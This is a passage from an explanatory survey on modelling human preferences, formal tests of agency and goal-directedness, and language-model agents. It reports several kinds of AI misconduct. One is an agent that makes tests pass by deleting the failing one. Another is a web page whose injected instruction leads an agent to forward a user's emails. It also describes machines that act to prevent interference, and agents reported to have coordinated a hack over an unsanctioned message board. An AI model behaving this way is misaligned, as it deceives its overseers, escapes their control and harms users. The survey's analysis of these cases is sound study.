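Each reward depends only on the current state s and action a, so paying someone 50 euros has the same value whether or not the payer had promised to, unless the description of the state includes the promise. Assigning utilities to whole histories avoids this, but then almost any behaviour fits some utility function. Someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges may like apples better, or may value exactly that sequence of purchases and nothing else.

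Describing a person's objectives with a single number also means assuming that they can always trade one value against another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between a democracy where they risk severe poverty and a richer country without political freedom. They propose a three-stage model of decisions, in which a person first judges the options separately by each value, such as freedom or security, then combines these judgements as far as possible, which may leave some options unranked, and finally acts on the result.

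A defender of preferences can reply that Russell defines human objectives as preferences among lotteries over complete futures, which include every promise kept or broken. A single utility function can't represent gaps in a person's preferences, but Jeffrey's sets of utility functions can. The defender can also point out that the three-stage model produces a preference ordering just before the person acts, so it explains where preferences come from without eliminating them.

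These answers work better for describing what someone wants than for finding it out. Nobody can ask a person to rank complete futures, so a machine has to generalise from a few choices, which requires knowing the reasons behind them. We could add values such as honesty and helpfulness to the utility function as measurable features, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that judging whether an action is helpful means first working out the other person's goal, which is the original problem.

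Some researchers would rather have AI systems follow standards suited to their roles, such as those of a good assistant, and have the people affected agree on those standards. An assistant doesn't need to know everything its employer wants from life. But someone still has to decide what a good assistant does when an addict who wants to quit asks for the drug.

### The mistake of fixed objectives

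Russell thinks these difficulties undermine what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify an objective and build a machine to pursue it. This model takes a definition of human intelligence, acting in ways likely to achieve one's objectives, and applies it to machines. He considers the definition "perfectly reasonable" for humans but a mistake for machines.

A person who acts rationally pursues their own objectives, whether or not they can write them down, while a machine in the standard model pursues the objectives someone wrote down for it, including any errors. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by maximising its score. It scored highly by crashing around in circles and never finished the race.

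This is harmless in a game, but Russell argues that it becomes more dangerous as machines become more capable, because a very capable machine might act in advance to stop anyone from interfering with its objective. He concludes that people who use machines with fixed objectives that may well differ from their own are being irrational, by the same definition they applied to the machine.

### Machines that are unsure what people want

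Russell's alternative is a machine that has to satisfy human preferences without being given them in advance. He describes this as an assistance game, in which only the person knows the reward function but the robot has to maximise it. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities as it observes the person. Unlike in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the person's behaviour can depend on the robot's presence, so they can teach it by giving instructions or demonstrating something slowly.

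One result is that such a robot has a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its plan is worth 10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. It can go ahead, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the person decide:

| Robot's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) | 2 |
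| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Let the person decide | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

Letting the person decide is best because they will stop the plan only if it is bad. The robot's uncertainty matters because the person can still provide information. If the robot could never learn more about what the person wants, it could treat the average of 2 as its objective and go ahead.

The calculation assumes that the person never makes a mistake. If they make the wrong decision with probability e, letting them decide is worth 6 − 10e. If they are wrong more than 40 per cent of the time, this is less than 2 and the robot should ignore them. The limit falls as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 95 per cent sure that the plan is good, it should ignore anyone who is wrong more than 5 per cent of the time. The robot's willingness to be switched off therefore depends on how good it thinks people's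 judgement is, and shrinks as it learns.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies here too. If the robot initially considers a chess player as likely to plan against their own goals as to plan normally, watching the player won't make either explanation more likely. Asking doesn't help, because a player who does everything backwards would also give the opposite of the true answer. The robot's designers have to supply the assumption that people mostly pursue what they want and mostly say what they mean. Russell agrees that the machine must take into account how people actually think. He lists this as an open problem, along with how a machine should decide when its actions affect several people, some of whom may wish others harm.

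Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that assistance games require a true utility function that the machine can identify. They propose a machine that forms no beliefs about what anyone actually wants, and tries instead to keep people able to reach a wide range of possible goals. Leaving aside delays, they measure one person's power in a given situation as

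log₂ (C₁² + C₂² + … + Cₙ²)

where each C is the probability that the person would reach a particular goal if they had it. Someone who can choose between two outcomes for certain has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. Someone with four possible goals and only an even chance of reaching whichever one they choose has log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits, so reliable options count for more. The machine then combines everyone's power in a way that gives priority to those who have least.

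This avoids having to identify the unwilling addict's true preference, but a machine that values every possible goal may protect options that nobody wants. Heitzig and Potham's claim that such a machine would be useful as well as safe is a working hypothesis. They also need a model of how people would act if they had each goal. That model is Armstrong and Mindermann's planner, which nobody can learn from behaviour without assuming something about what people want.

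## Formal tests of whether a system is an agent, since 2000

A machine that infers what people want is built on the assumption that they want something. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, a chess player who wants nothing and follows a fixed habit makes the same moves as one who wants to win, so the moves alone can't confirm that assumption. Anyone defining an agent precisely has to say what would distinguish the two players, or accept that nothing would.

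### An ideal agent outside its world

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined an ideal agent called AIXI. It considers every computer program that could be producing its perceptions and rewards, and discards those that contradict its experience so far. Each remaining program gets a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Nobody can build it, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, some of which never finish running.

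In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter used the same weights to define the intelligence of any agent:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy, μ is an environment, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces that environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in it. Like Russell and Subramanian's formula, this one averages over environments, but it sets their probabilities by how simple they are. A person has a score on this measure, but no procedure can calculate it exactly. The score would also depend heavily on how well the person did in very simple environments, unlike the one people live in.

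Both definitions place the agent outside its environment, with only percepts and actions passing between them. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant object that real agents are part of the world they are trying to understand. Someone playing a video game is in roughly AIXI's position, because nothing in the game can directly alter their brain. Outside the game, that person is smaller than the world and cannot hold a complete model of it, especially since the model would have to include both the person and the model itself. They are also made of the same material as everything else, so an alcoholic drink can change how they reason an hour later, and when they decide whether to have one, they have to predict the decisions of a slightly different agent.

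Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, asks which parts of the world are agents, starting from the observation that the laws of physics are the same where there is a person and where there isn't. He proposes that an entity is a pattern in space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. A living body fits this definition because half a body is far rarer than a whole one, but a soap bubble fits it too. Biehl also defines perception and action for such entities, but he does not define the pursuit of goals. Other researchers start with a system already marked off from its surroundings and test whether it has a goal.

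### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's stances into competing hypotheses. A device is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent is something that acts to achieve a goal. Their test has four steps:

1. List the possible devices, and give each a starting probability.
2. List the possible agents in the same way. Each has a goal and usually takes one of the best actions for it, but sometimes makes a mistake.
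3. Work out how probable the observed behaviour is on average for the devices (M_d) and for the agents (M_g).
4. Starting from even odds, apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

A falling stone is classed as a device, because physics predicts its curved path and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the curve. The main network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is classed as an agent. Described as a device, it is a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win" is a short description that predicts a good deal. A thermostat is borderline, because the device description, "heat when the room is below the setting", and the agent description, "keep the room near the setting", are about equally simple.

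Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a triangle that they moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The devices on their list could respond only to the triangle's last move and whatever was directly in front of it, and the agents were each trying to reach one of the balloons. The odds below follow from their published figures:

| Path of the triangle | Verdict | Odds |
|---|---|---|
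| In circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 100 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| At random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The inefficient path is better evidence of a goal than the direct one, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and a system that simply reacted to walls would be unlikely to end up there.

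On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. Orseau and colleagues' test overwhelmingly favoured an agent, but only because they had allowed agents to change goals. If every agent on the list had to keep a single goal, the same path would have favoured a device by about a trillion to one. People often change goals, so whether a person passes this test can depend on how much goal-changing the observer allows.

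The result also depends on the list of devices. If the list includes every possible program, one of them is a program that plans a route to the blue balloon, so the device explanation can never do much worse than the agent explanation. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving less weight to devices that need a lot of computing time. But their formula doesn't penalize agents for the computing time they use to plan, so almost anything might then look like an agent. To offset this, they suggest a heavier penalty for complicated goals. These adjustments are reasonable, but nothing about the triangle itself determines how large they should be.

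Suppose we apply the test to a commuter who takes the same route every day. The rule "turn left at the bank, then right at the church" predicts their behaviour about as well as the goal "they want to get to work". If someone closes a road on the route, only the goal predicts that the commuter will look for another way to work.

### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Its example of a non-agent is a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is not an agent because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider, but a test based only on what a system actually does may mistake it for one because it stops the water so well.

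They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but there is ice on the floor, and a quarter of the time it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If we make the ice so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way three times in four, choosing right gets the cheese only 30 per cent of the time, and a mouse that wants cheese should learn to choose left. It should also switch to the left if we leave the ice unchanged but usually put the cheese there.

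A mouse that switches in both cases might want the cheese, or it might just want to be in the right-hand or left-hand square. Kenton and colleagues separate these possibilities with further experiments:

1. Make the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up. If it stops adapting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.
2. Make the choice of left or right have no effect at all. If the mouse still adapts when the cheese moves, it isn't adapting for the sake of what its choice brings about.

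The procedure finds both the decision and the objective without anyone first specifying which system is the agent. The mouse must be able to learn about each change, for example through repeated trials.

A thermostat fails the test. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, imagines wiring its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room drops below the setting, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, which makes the room colder, so the air conditioner stays on. The thermostat never reverses its response. But if its designers had known about the air conditioner, they would have built it differently. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, while the thermostat alone is not. This makes precise Richard Taylor's 1950 complaint that a thermostat's purpose is really that of the people who installed it. Similarly,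 for many programs trained by reward, the training process adapts to a new environment, but the finished program usually doesn't unless someone retrains it.

The test can also reveal influence that a simpler analysis misses. Other researchers had proposed a recommendation system that chooses articles using clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinions, instead of actual clicks. They argued that it would have no incentive to change those opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such a model from records of past users. If articles had changed those users' opinions differently, the records, the model and the recommendations would have been different too. The system as a whole therefore adapts to how it influences people, and Kenton and colleagues define that as trying to influence them.

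Kenton and colleagues regard people as the clearest examples of agents, because people usually adapt when told that their actions will have different effects. But they acknowledge that people can be almost perfect agents in some contexts and as easy to manipulate as tools in others. Someone who lurches when stepping onto a broken escalator knows it isn't moving but hasn't adapted their stride. By this test, the person is an agent when deciding to take the escalator but not when stepping onto it.

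The proof that the procedure works is less helpful for people, because it assumes that agents respond to every change in the best possible way. A person who wants the cheese but misunderstands the ice would look like someone who doesn't want the cheese.

### Scoring goal-directedness

The mouse test gives a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead score how well a goal predicts behaviour. They do not assume that the system pursues the goal competently. For each level of success it could have, they take the most random behaviour that achieves that level, so that the prediction assumes nothing except the goal. In simple cases this gives the noisily rational formula that researchers use to infer goals, in which β measures how reliably the system chooses well. Let P_β(d) be the probability that the formula gives to option d. The score is the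 improvement over guessing at random, for whichever β predicts best:

G = max over β of E[Σ (log P_β(d) − log(1/n))]

The sum runs over the system's decisions, n is the number of options at each, and E is the average over what the system actually does.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. The best prediction gives the move towards the cheese a probability of 0.8, which happens when β is log 2. Using natural logarithms, the score is

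0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 − log 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

The same calculation for other mice gives:

| How often the mouse moves towards the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as highly as one that always runs towards it, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, since avoiding cheese every time is unlikely to be an accident, and note that one could put a minus sign on the score in such cases. If someone connected Levine's thermostat to the air conditioner, it would reliably do the worst thing for the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees, but without the minus sign it would score as highly for that goal as it did before.

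The score measures how much evidence the behaviour provides that the system has a goal, not how strongly the system desires it. Doubling every utility, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change the score. The score is zero for any goal the system cannot affect, so a prisoner in a locked cell scores zero for leaving, however much he wants to. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions. Someone who makes ten such choices perfectly scores 6.9 instead of 0.69, but they don't want the cheese ten times as much.

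MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated world where a program has to reach a goal along the edge of a cliff. Scores fell towards zero as they made the program act more randomly. They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal area from one square to four. The score for the true goal fell again, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence that the program was aiming for it. But the score stayed high when they had a computer search for the goal that best fitted the program's behaviour. The program always went to the nearest part of the goal area, so it behaved as if only those squares were the goal.

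The researcher has to limit which outcomes a goal may refer to, because if the goal can be "to do exactly what I do", anyone who behaves predictably is perfectly goal-directed. Computing the score also requires knowing what would happen if the system behaved differently. That is easy to find out in a simulation, but for a person's career it requires a model of how the career would have gone if they had made other choices.

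### Agents as predictors

All three tests treat a goal as something an agent tries to achieve, whereas active inference, a theory from neuroscience, treats it as something the agent expects to perceive. Levine compares active inference agents with the utility maximisers of economics and finds that they share most of their mathematics. Both have a model of how hidden states of the world produce observations and how actions change those states, but they differ in how they update their beliefs and choose actions.

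A utility maximiser updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, which can mean adding up probabilities over a vast number of possible states. The predictor has a limited set of beliefs available and adopts the one with the lowest free energy:

free energy = distance from the exact Bayesian belief − log P(observation)

The last term doesn't depend on which belief the agent adopts, so minimising free energy finds the available belief closest to the exact one. The agent can do this without working out the exact belief first. Like resource-rational analysis, the theory builds the limits of the mind into the definition.

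To choose actions, the predictor has a goal distribution g, which gives a high probability to the observations it would like to make. The surprise of an observation x is −log g(x). In Levine's example, a creature's goal distribution strongly favours a body temperature near 37°C. Being cold is therefore surprising to it, so it reaches for a coat. The predictor prefers the policy with the lowest value of

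expected surprise relative to the goal − expected information about the world

An old objection to the theory is that anyone who wants to avoid surprise should sit in a dark, quiet room. To see the theory's answer, suppose a hungry person can stay in such a room or go to the kitchen, where there is an even chance of finding food. Their goal distribution gives being fed a probability of 0.9 and staying hungry 0.1.

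| | Dark room | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Expected surprise relative to their own prediction | 0 | 0.69 |
| Expected surprise relative to the goal | 2.30 | 1.20 |
| Expected information | 0 | 0.69 |
| Surprise relative to the goal, less information | 2.30 | 0.51 |

The objection holds for someone who minimises the top row, because they know exactly what the dark room will be like. But they also know they'll be hungry there, which is very surprising relative to the goal. The kitchen is better even if we ignore the information they gain by going there.

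This answer makes the predictor look much like a utility maximiser. If we define the utility of an observation as log g(x), minimising surprise relative to the goal is the same as maximising expected utility, and Levine notes that we can turn any bounded utility function over observations into a goal distribution. The two agents act differently because of the information term. A utility maximiser checks for traffic before crossing the road only because what it sees might change what it does, whereas a predictor has some reason to check even if it has already decided to stay on the kerb.

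People often find out things they have no use for. This seems to favour the predictor but isn't decisive, because a utility maximiser can also value knowledge for its own sake. Levine describes the information term as a substitute for planning that takes less computation, so it may be more useful to test whether people seek information even when a little planning would show them that it cannot help.

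### Do capable agents need a model of the world?

Utility maximisers and predictors both have a model of the world by definition. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require one, because the world is its own best model and an agent can keep looking at it. Three recent papers prove theorems against this view.

The idea behind Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, is that we can work out what an agent knows by finding the point at which it changes its mind. Suppose drug B cures half of all patients, and drug A cures only some of those with a certain hidden condition. We tell a doctor what share of patients have the condition, and she switches from B to A once the share passes 62.5 per cent. At that point the two drugs must be equally good by her reckoning, so if A cures a proportion p of patients with the condition,

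0.625 × p = 0.5

and p = 0.8. We have learned what she thinks of drug A without asking her. By repeating this with many different changes to the environment, we can reconstruct everything that affects the outcome and how each part influences the others. Richens and Everitt prove that this works for nearly every possible environment. If the agent always makes the best choice, the reconstruction is exact, and if it does slightly worse, the errors are correspondingly small. They also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model has the information it needs to adapt well.

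The theorem has demanding conditions. We must know the agent's utility function and tell the agent about each change to its environment, and it must do well after every change of a certain kind to any part of that environment. Its decision must also not affect the other parts of the environment that determine its utility. This last condition holds for a doctor making a diagnosis but not for a pedestrian, whose first step changes what happens next.

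Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, remove this last restriction by considering agents that can pursue long sequences of goals. Suppose an agent can try a stiff key as often as necessary, and we want to know how often it predicts the key will turn. We let it choose between two tasks: making the key turn at most k times in the next hundred tries, or making it turn more than k times. A competent agent chooses the task that is more likely to succeed. If it switches from the second task to the first when k reaches about 70, it is acting as if the key turns about 70 per cent of the time.

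Let P be the true probability that an action leads to a certain result. If the agent can handle goals with up to n steps, and its chance of achieving them is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, the error in the estimate of P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 this gives:

| Steps in the longest goals | At least 80% of the best possible success rate | At least 10% of it |
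|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 10,001 | 0.008 | 0.02 |

Even an agent that mostly fails must have an accurate model if its goals are long enough. But an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action does not need one, because it only has to know which action is best, not how likely that action is to work. Agents can also know little about rare events.

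Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed laws, that the agent can see all of it and get from any state to any other, and that the agent never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that can't see everything, and to agents that choose partly at random if they reach more than half of the best possible success rate. So an agent can't avoid learning about its world by randomising, although randomising makes the reconstruction less accurate.

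These theorems don't rule out Levine's thermostat, which works well without a model as long as its output goes to a heater. But they do imply that a device that kept the room at 20 degrees whatever someone connected it to would need to keep track of what its output did. So Brooks may be right about agents that pursue one simple goal in stable surroundings, but wrong about agents meant to cope with anything.

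These results show that the agent has information about its environment, but leave open how it stores that information. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term "world model" for everything from video generators to learned simulators. In the theorems, it means only that an observer could work out the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices. An enormous table of the right action for every goal and history would count, although nothing in it looks like a map. Savage's theorem also derives probabilities from choices, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent, while these theorems assume that the agent is competent.

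People meet the conditions only in some situations. In Richens and Everitt's example, a doctor moves to a new ward where every patient has had an unfamiliar treatment. She cannot experiment on them, so she can do well only if she understands what the treatment does. But few people could reliably carry out a goal with 101 steps of the required kind, and for 11 steps the guarantee is too weak to be very informative. People may well have good models of the world, but for most of what they do, the evidence must come from other sources.

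### Does it depend on who is looking?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues argue that no test can settle whether something is an agent without some prior choices by the observer. They start from a definition with four conditions and argue that each depends on such a choice:

- An agent has a boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we can treat as part of the person or as part of their surroundings.
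- It is the source of its actions. Whether Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent depends on which variables the researcher puts in the causal model, as they themselves acknowledge.
- It has a goal. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees fits the goal of outputting 20 degrees, and a rock fits the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
- It adapts. We can describe someone who carries an umbrella only when it rains as changing their behaviour with the weather, or as following one rule that never changes.

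They call the whole set of choices a reference frame and conclude that agency exists only relative to a frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they say they have yet to define a frame formally or provide a proof.

The examples make a good case that the observer has to choose a frame, but they are less convincing on the claim that the choice is arbitrary. Once the frame is fixed, the answer depends on the facts. If we draw the boundary around the thermostat and leave out its designers, the thermostat will not adapt to the air conditioner, whoever is watching. Some frames also suit a given purpose better than others. Speed depends on a frame of reference too, but the road is the right frame for enforcing a speed limit. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power could be a way to choose between frames.

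For people, the boundary is the most practical of the four choices. Someone with a poor memory may keep every appointment by writing them all in a notebook, but hardly any without it. Whether they are good at pursuing their goals depends on whether we count the notebook as part of them. A court or an employer usually has a reason to prefer one answer, based on what they want to know.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their arguments use the mouse and its cheese. If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse searching for some gets the same score as one wandering about. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, its behaviour can't show whether it was trying to reach the black hole. MacDermott and colleagues' formula correctly gives zero in both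 cases, because it measures evidence of a goal and the behaviour provides none. The examples show only that a score of zero doesn't mean the mouse has no goal, which MacDermott and colleagues had already said.

A second mouse makes the measure harder to apply. If both want the cheese and only one can have it, a mouse that moves away may have a poor sense of smell or may be bluffing. To tell which, we need to know what it thinks the other mouse will do, which depends on what the other mouse thinks about the first. Methods for calculating the best strategies exist, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of decisions. This difficulty is a serious problem for applying the measure to people, who spend much of their lives anticipating each other, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to measure.

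Rajcic and Søgaard's best argument is that experiments cannot establish exactly what a system's goal is. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, anything yellow or just to stop being hungry. We can rule out some of these by swapping the cheese for something else, much as Kenton and colleagues would change the ice. But we can always describe the goal in more detail, so no finite number of experiments will rule out every alternative. The same difficulty arose in the cliff experiment, where the program's behaviour fitted a narrower goal than the one it had been trained to pursue.

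Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether a system's goal can be identified by looking inside it. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained other programs to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. These programs did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that systems don't store their goals in any standard form, so two networks with the same goal can look completely different inside. That is plausible, but the experiment is weak support for it, because the networks only sorted points into groups and a different way of reading their internal numbers might have worked.

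Rajcic and Søgaard think researchers can keep using these measures if they state their assumptions openly and apply the measures only where those assumptions are reasonable. They regard a score as describing how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system alone. The score is objective in the limited sense that two researchers who agree on the model and the data will get the same result, but it doesn't show whether they were right to describe the goal as cheese.

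This applies to people too, although people can tell us what they want. One of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples is a therapist who tells a client that she is really searching for recognition. The client may have thought she wanted a promotion, and everything she has done so far may fit both descriptions. If she gets the promotion, nobody notices, and she starts looking for another job, then the therapist's description predicted her behavior better. That description still doesn't specify whose recognition she wants.

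## Language models as agents, 2023–2026

People clearly have goals, even when they misjudge them, but it is disputed whether language models do. A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one word or part of a word at a time. Given a question, it produces an answer and stops. A language-model agent is the same kind of model run in a loop, in which it reads results, chooses actions to take with tools, and continues until the task ends.

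### The parts of a language-model agent

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, describe such an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is the software around the model. It decides what text the model receives, carries out the actions the model asks for, stores notes and files, and checks the work. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a program that fails one of its tests:

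1. The harness gives the model the request and a list of tools.
2. The model outputs a command to open a file.
3. The harness opens the file and adds its contents to the text.
4. The model outputs a change to one line and a command to run the tests.
5. The harness makes the change, runs the tests and adds the results to the text. The loop continues until the tests pass or the budget runs out.

The definition of an agent fits this without much strain:

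| Part of the definition | Agent repairing the program | Model that answers once |
|---|---|---|
| Percepts | The request, the files and the test results | The question |
| Actions | Commands that open, change and run files | The answer |
| Memory | The text so far, and any saved notes | Nothing after the answer |
| Environment | The computer and the programmer | Whoever reads the answer |
| Agent program | The model and the harness | The model |

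Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same percept sequence can lead to different actions. The agent function therefore has to give a probability for each action instead of a single action. Because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, the harness selects which parts of the percept sequence the model sees at each step.

Guo and colleagues cite SWE-agent, a project that substantially improved a model's results at repairing software by redesigning its interface with the computer, without changing the model. A model's failure at a task may therefore show only that it can't do the task with that harness.

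A model that answers once is an agent under Russell and Norvig's 1995 definition, which allows a program's input and output to be only strings of symbols. Franklin and Graesser's definition excludes it, because the answer doesn't affect anything the model reads later. A chatbot in a long conversation comes slightly closer to meeting their definition, since its replies influence what the user types next. Guo and colleagues require a closed loop, in which the system adapts to the results of its own actions.

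The length of the tasks that language models can complete as agents has grown quickly. Researchers measure a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and track the length at which a model succeeds about half the time. Levine reports that on a suite of software tasks, this length rose from seconds in 2019 to about sixteen hours in May 2026.

### Whose objective is it?

A cleaning robot's designers specify its objective separately from its sensor data. A language-model agent usually receives its instructions as text, along with web pages, emails and test results. Foster (2026) points out in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that nothing in such a system's structure separates observations from commands. If a web page contains the sentence "forward the user's emails to this address", the agent may treat this percept as its objective and forward the emails.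 Security researchers call this prompt injection.

The user's instruction is only one candidate for the objective. Developers first train a model to predict human writing, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Many also reward it for solving problems whose answers a computer can check. This reward is a performance measure in Russell and Norvig's sense, and it shapes the model. But Levine notes that the finished model often doesn't pursue the reward, especially when its new surroundings differ from those in training. No existing theory predicts what a model will pursue from how its developers trained it.

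Suppose the agent in our example makes the tests pass by deleting the one that failed. It may have followed the instruction too literally, pursued whatever earned rewards in training, or repeated a habit picked up from other people's code. Rewording the request as "repair the program and leave the tests alone" separates some of these explanations. An agent that was pursuing the instruction should now stop deleting tests. If it continues, the instruction was not its whole objective, but we still can't tell whether it was pursuing reward or repeating a habit that rewards had strengthened.

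An objective can also come from another machine. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is about a hack of the AI company Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents coordinated over several days on an unsanctioned message board. Levine writes that hundreds of agents had adopted this goal from another AI agent, not from any human.

### What "agent" has come to mean

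In 1995, Wooldridge and Jennings warned that "agent" might become a noise term. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, argues that something similar has happened. At one AI conference, a paper about "agents" described language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, and another described programs that learned to play hide-and-seek. Companies also define the word differently. Anthropic reserves it for systems in which a language model directs its own process and use of tools. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, includes any system that uses a language model to decide the control flow of an application. A program that uses a language model to choose which of two folders an email belongs in seems to meet LangChain's definition but not Anthropic's.

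Bent proposes three minimum requirements. An agent must change its environment in a lasting and measurable way, pursue goals by planning over several steps, and keep track of the state of its environment across interactions. A basic chatbot fails the first requirement. Systems that meet all three vary along five dimensions, including autonomy and how well they learn.

These requirements would make the word more useful for comparing products, but the one about goals goes too far. Bent says that an agent's goals should adapt to the environment and not be fixed targets for optimisation. A strict reading would exclude a chess program that only ever tries to win, and the perfectly rational agent of economics, whose utility function never changes.

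Foster defines an agent as a computational entity with a goal, a memory that persists across interactions, an interface with its environment, and a "policy generator" that works out what to do while the agent is running. The policy generator is the main feature that separates agents from other programs. Foster's example of a non-agent is a Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps a group of computers in a chosen state by applying corrections its developers wrote in advance.

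Foster anticipates the objection that a trained language model is also a fixed mathematical function while it runs, so its agent function exists in advance just as much as the operator's does. Foster answers that nobody had to describe the task beforehand. A developer must tell the operator what to do in each situation, but a language-model agent can receive a goal in ordinary words and use tools that nobody prepared for it. The systems do differ in how much work their designers had to do, but the difference is one of degree, and we couldn't find it by comparing their tables of percepts and actions.

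In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper from the company Wyrde AI, Ferreira (2026) requires an agent to have standing intent, meaning commitments that last while nothing is happening. The agent must also perceive its situation, judge what matters in it, choose within constraints and revise its behaviour afterwards. Ferreira imagines an assistant that notices a critical warning from a system at work, a burst of family messages about a school event, and an alert that its user has not moved for hours. The warning should come first, but the messages should take priority if they are about a child on the way to hospital. The assistant can't work out this order from the signals alone, and has to weigh them against what its user has asked it to look after.

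A thermostat, a script and a model that only responds all fall short of Ferreira's minimum for an agent. Ferreira still counts the thermostat as delegated, because its setting records what someone authorised it to do, but calls it a delegated system rather than a delegated agent.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system but not an agent. It defines an AI system, roughly, as a machine-based system that has some objective, stated or unstated, and infers from its input what to produce, such as a prediction, a text or a decision. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The definition does cover a model that gives only a single answer, which most recent definitions of an agent exclude.

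| Definition | Thermostat | Model that answers once | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig, 1995 | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Guo and colleagues | Unclear: it closes a loop but hardly reasons | Not an agent | Agent |
| Bent | Not an agent: it only reacts | Not an agent | Agent |
| Foster | Not an agent: its rule is fixed | Not an agent | Not an agent, since a person is not usually called a computational entity |
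| Ferreira | Not an agent | Not an agent | Agent |
| EU AI Act ("AI system") | Outside, if people wrote its rules | AI system | Outside: not a machine |

The newer definitions differ from the old one mainly by requiring lasting memory, which gives odd results in borderline cases. A chatbot that remembers its user's projects from week to week could qualify as an agent under Foster's definition, but would stop qualifying when the user switched its memory off. A person who can no longer form lasting memories would also be hard to classify, even though they can still make a cup of tea because they want one. Lasting memory is a sensible place for engineers to draw a line, because they have to decide when to shut a system down and what to do with its records, but it is a poor guide to whether something has a goal at this moment.

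### Ability and effort

A model that fails at a task may lack the ability or may not be aiming at the goal. In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed to separate the two by first measuring the abilities a task requires. Suppose a model has to read three numbers and add them up. Tested separately, it reads a number correctly 98 per cent of the time and adds correctly 99 per cent of the time. If it used these abilities fully, it would succeed in

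0.98³ × 0.99 ≈ 93 per cent

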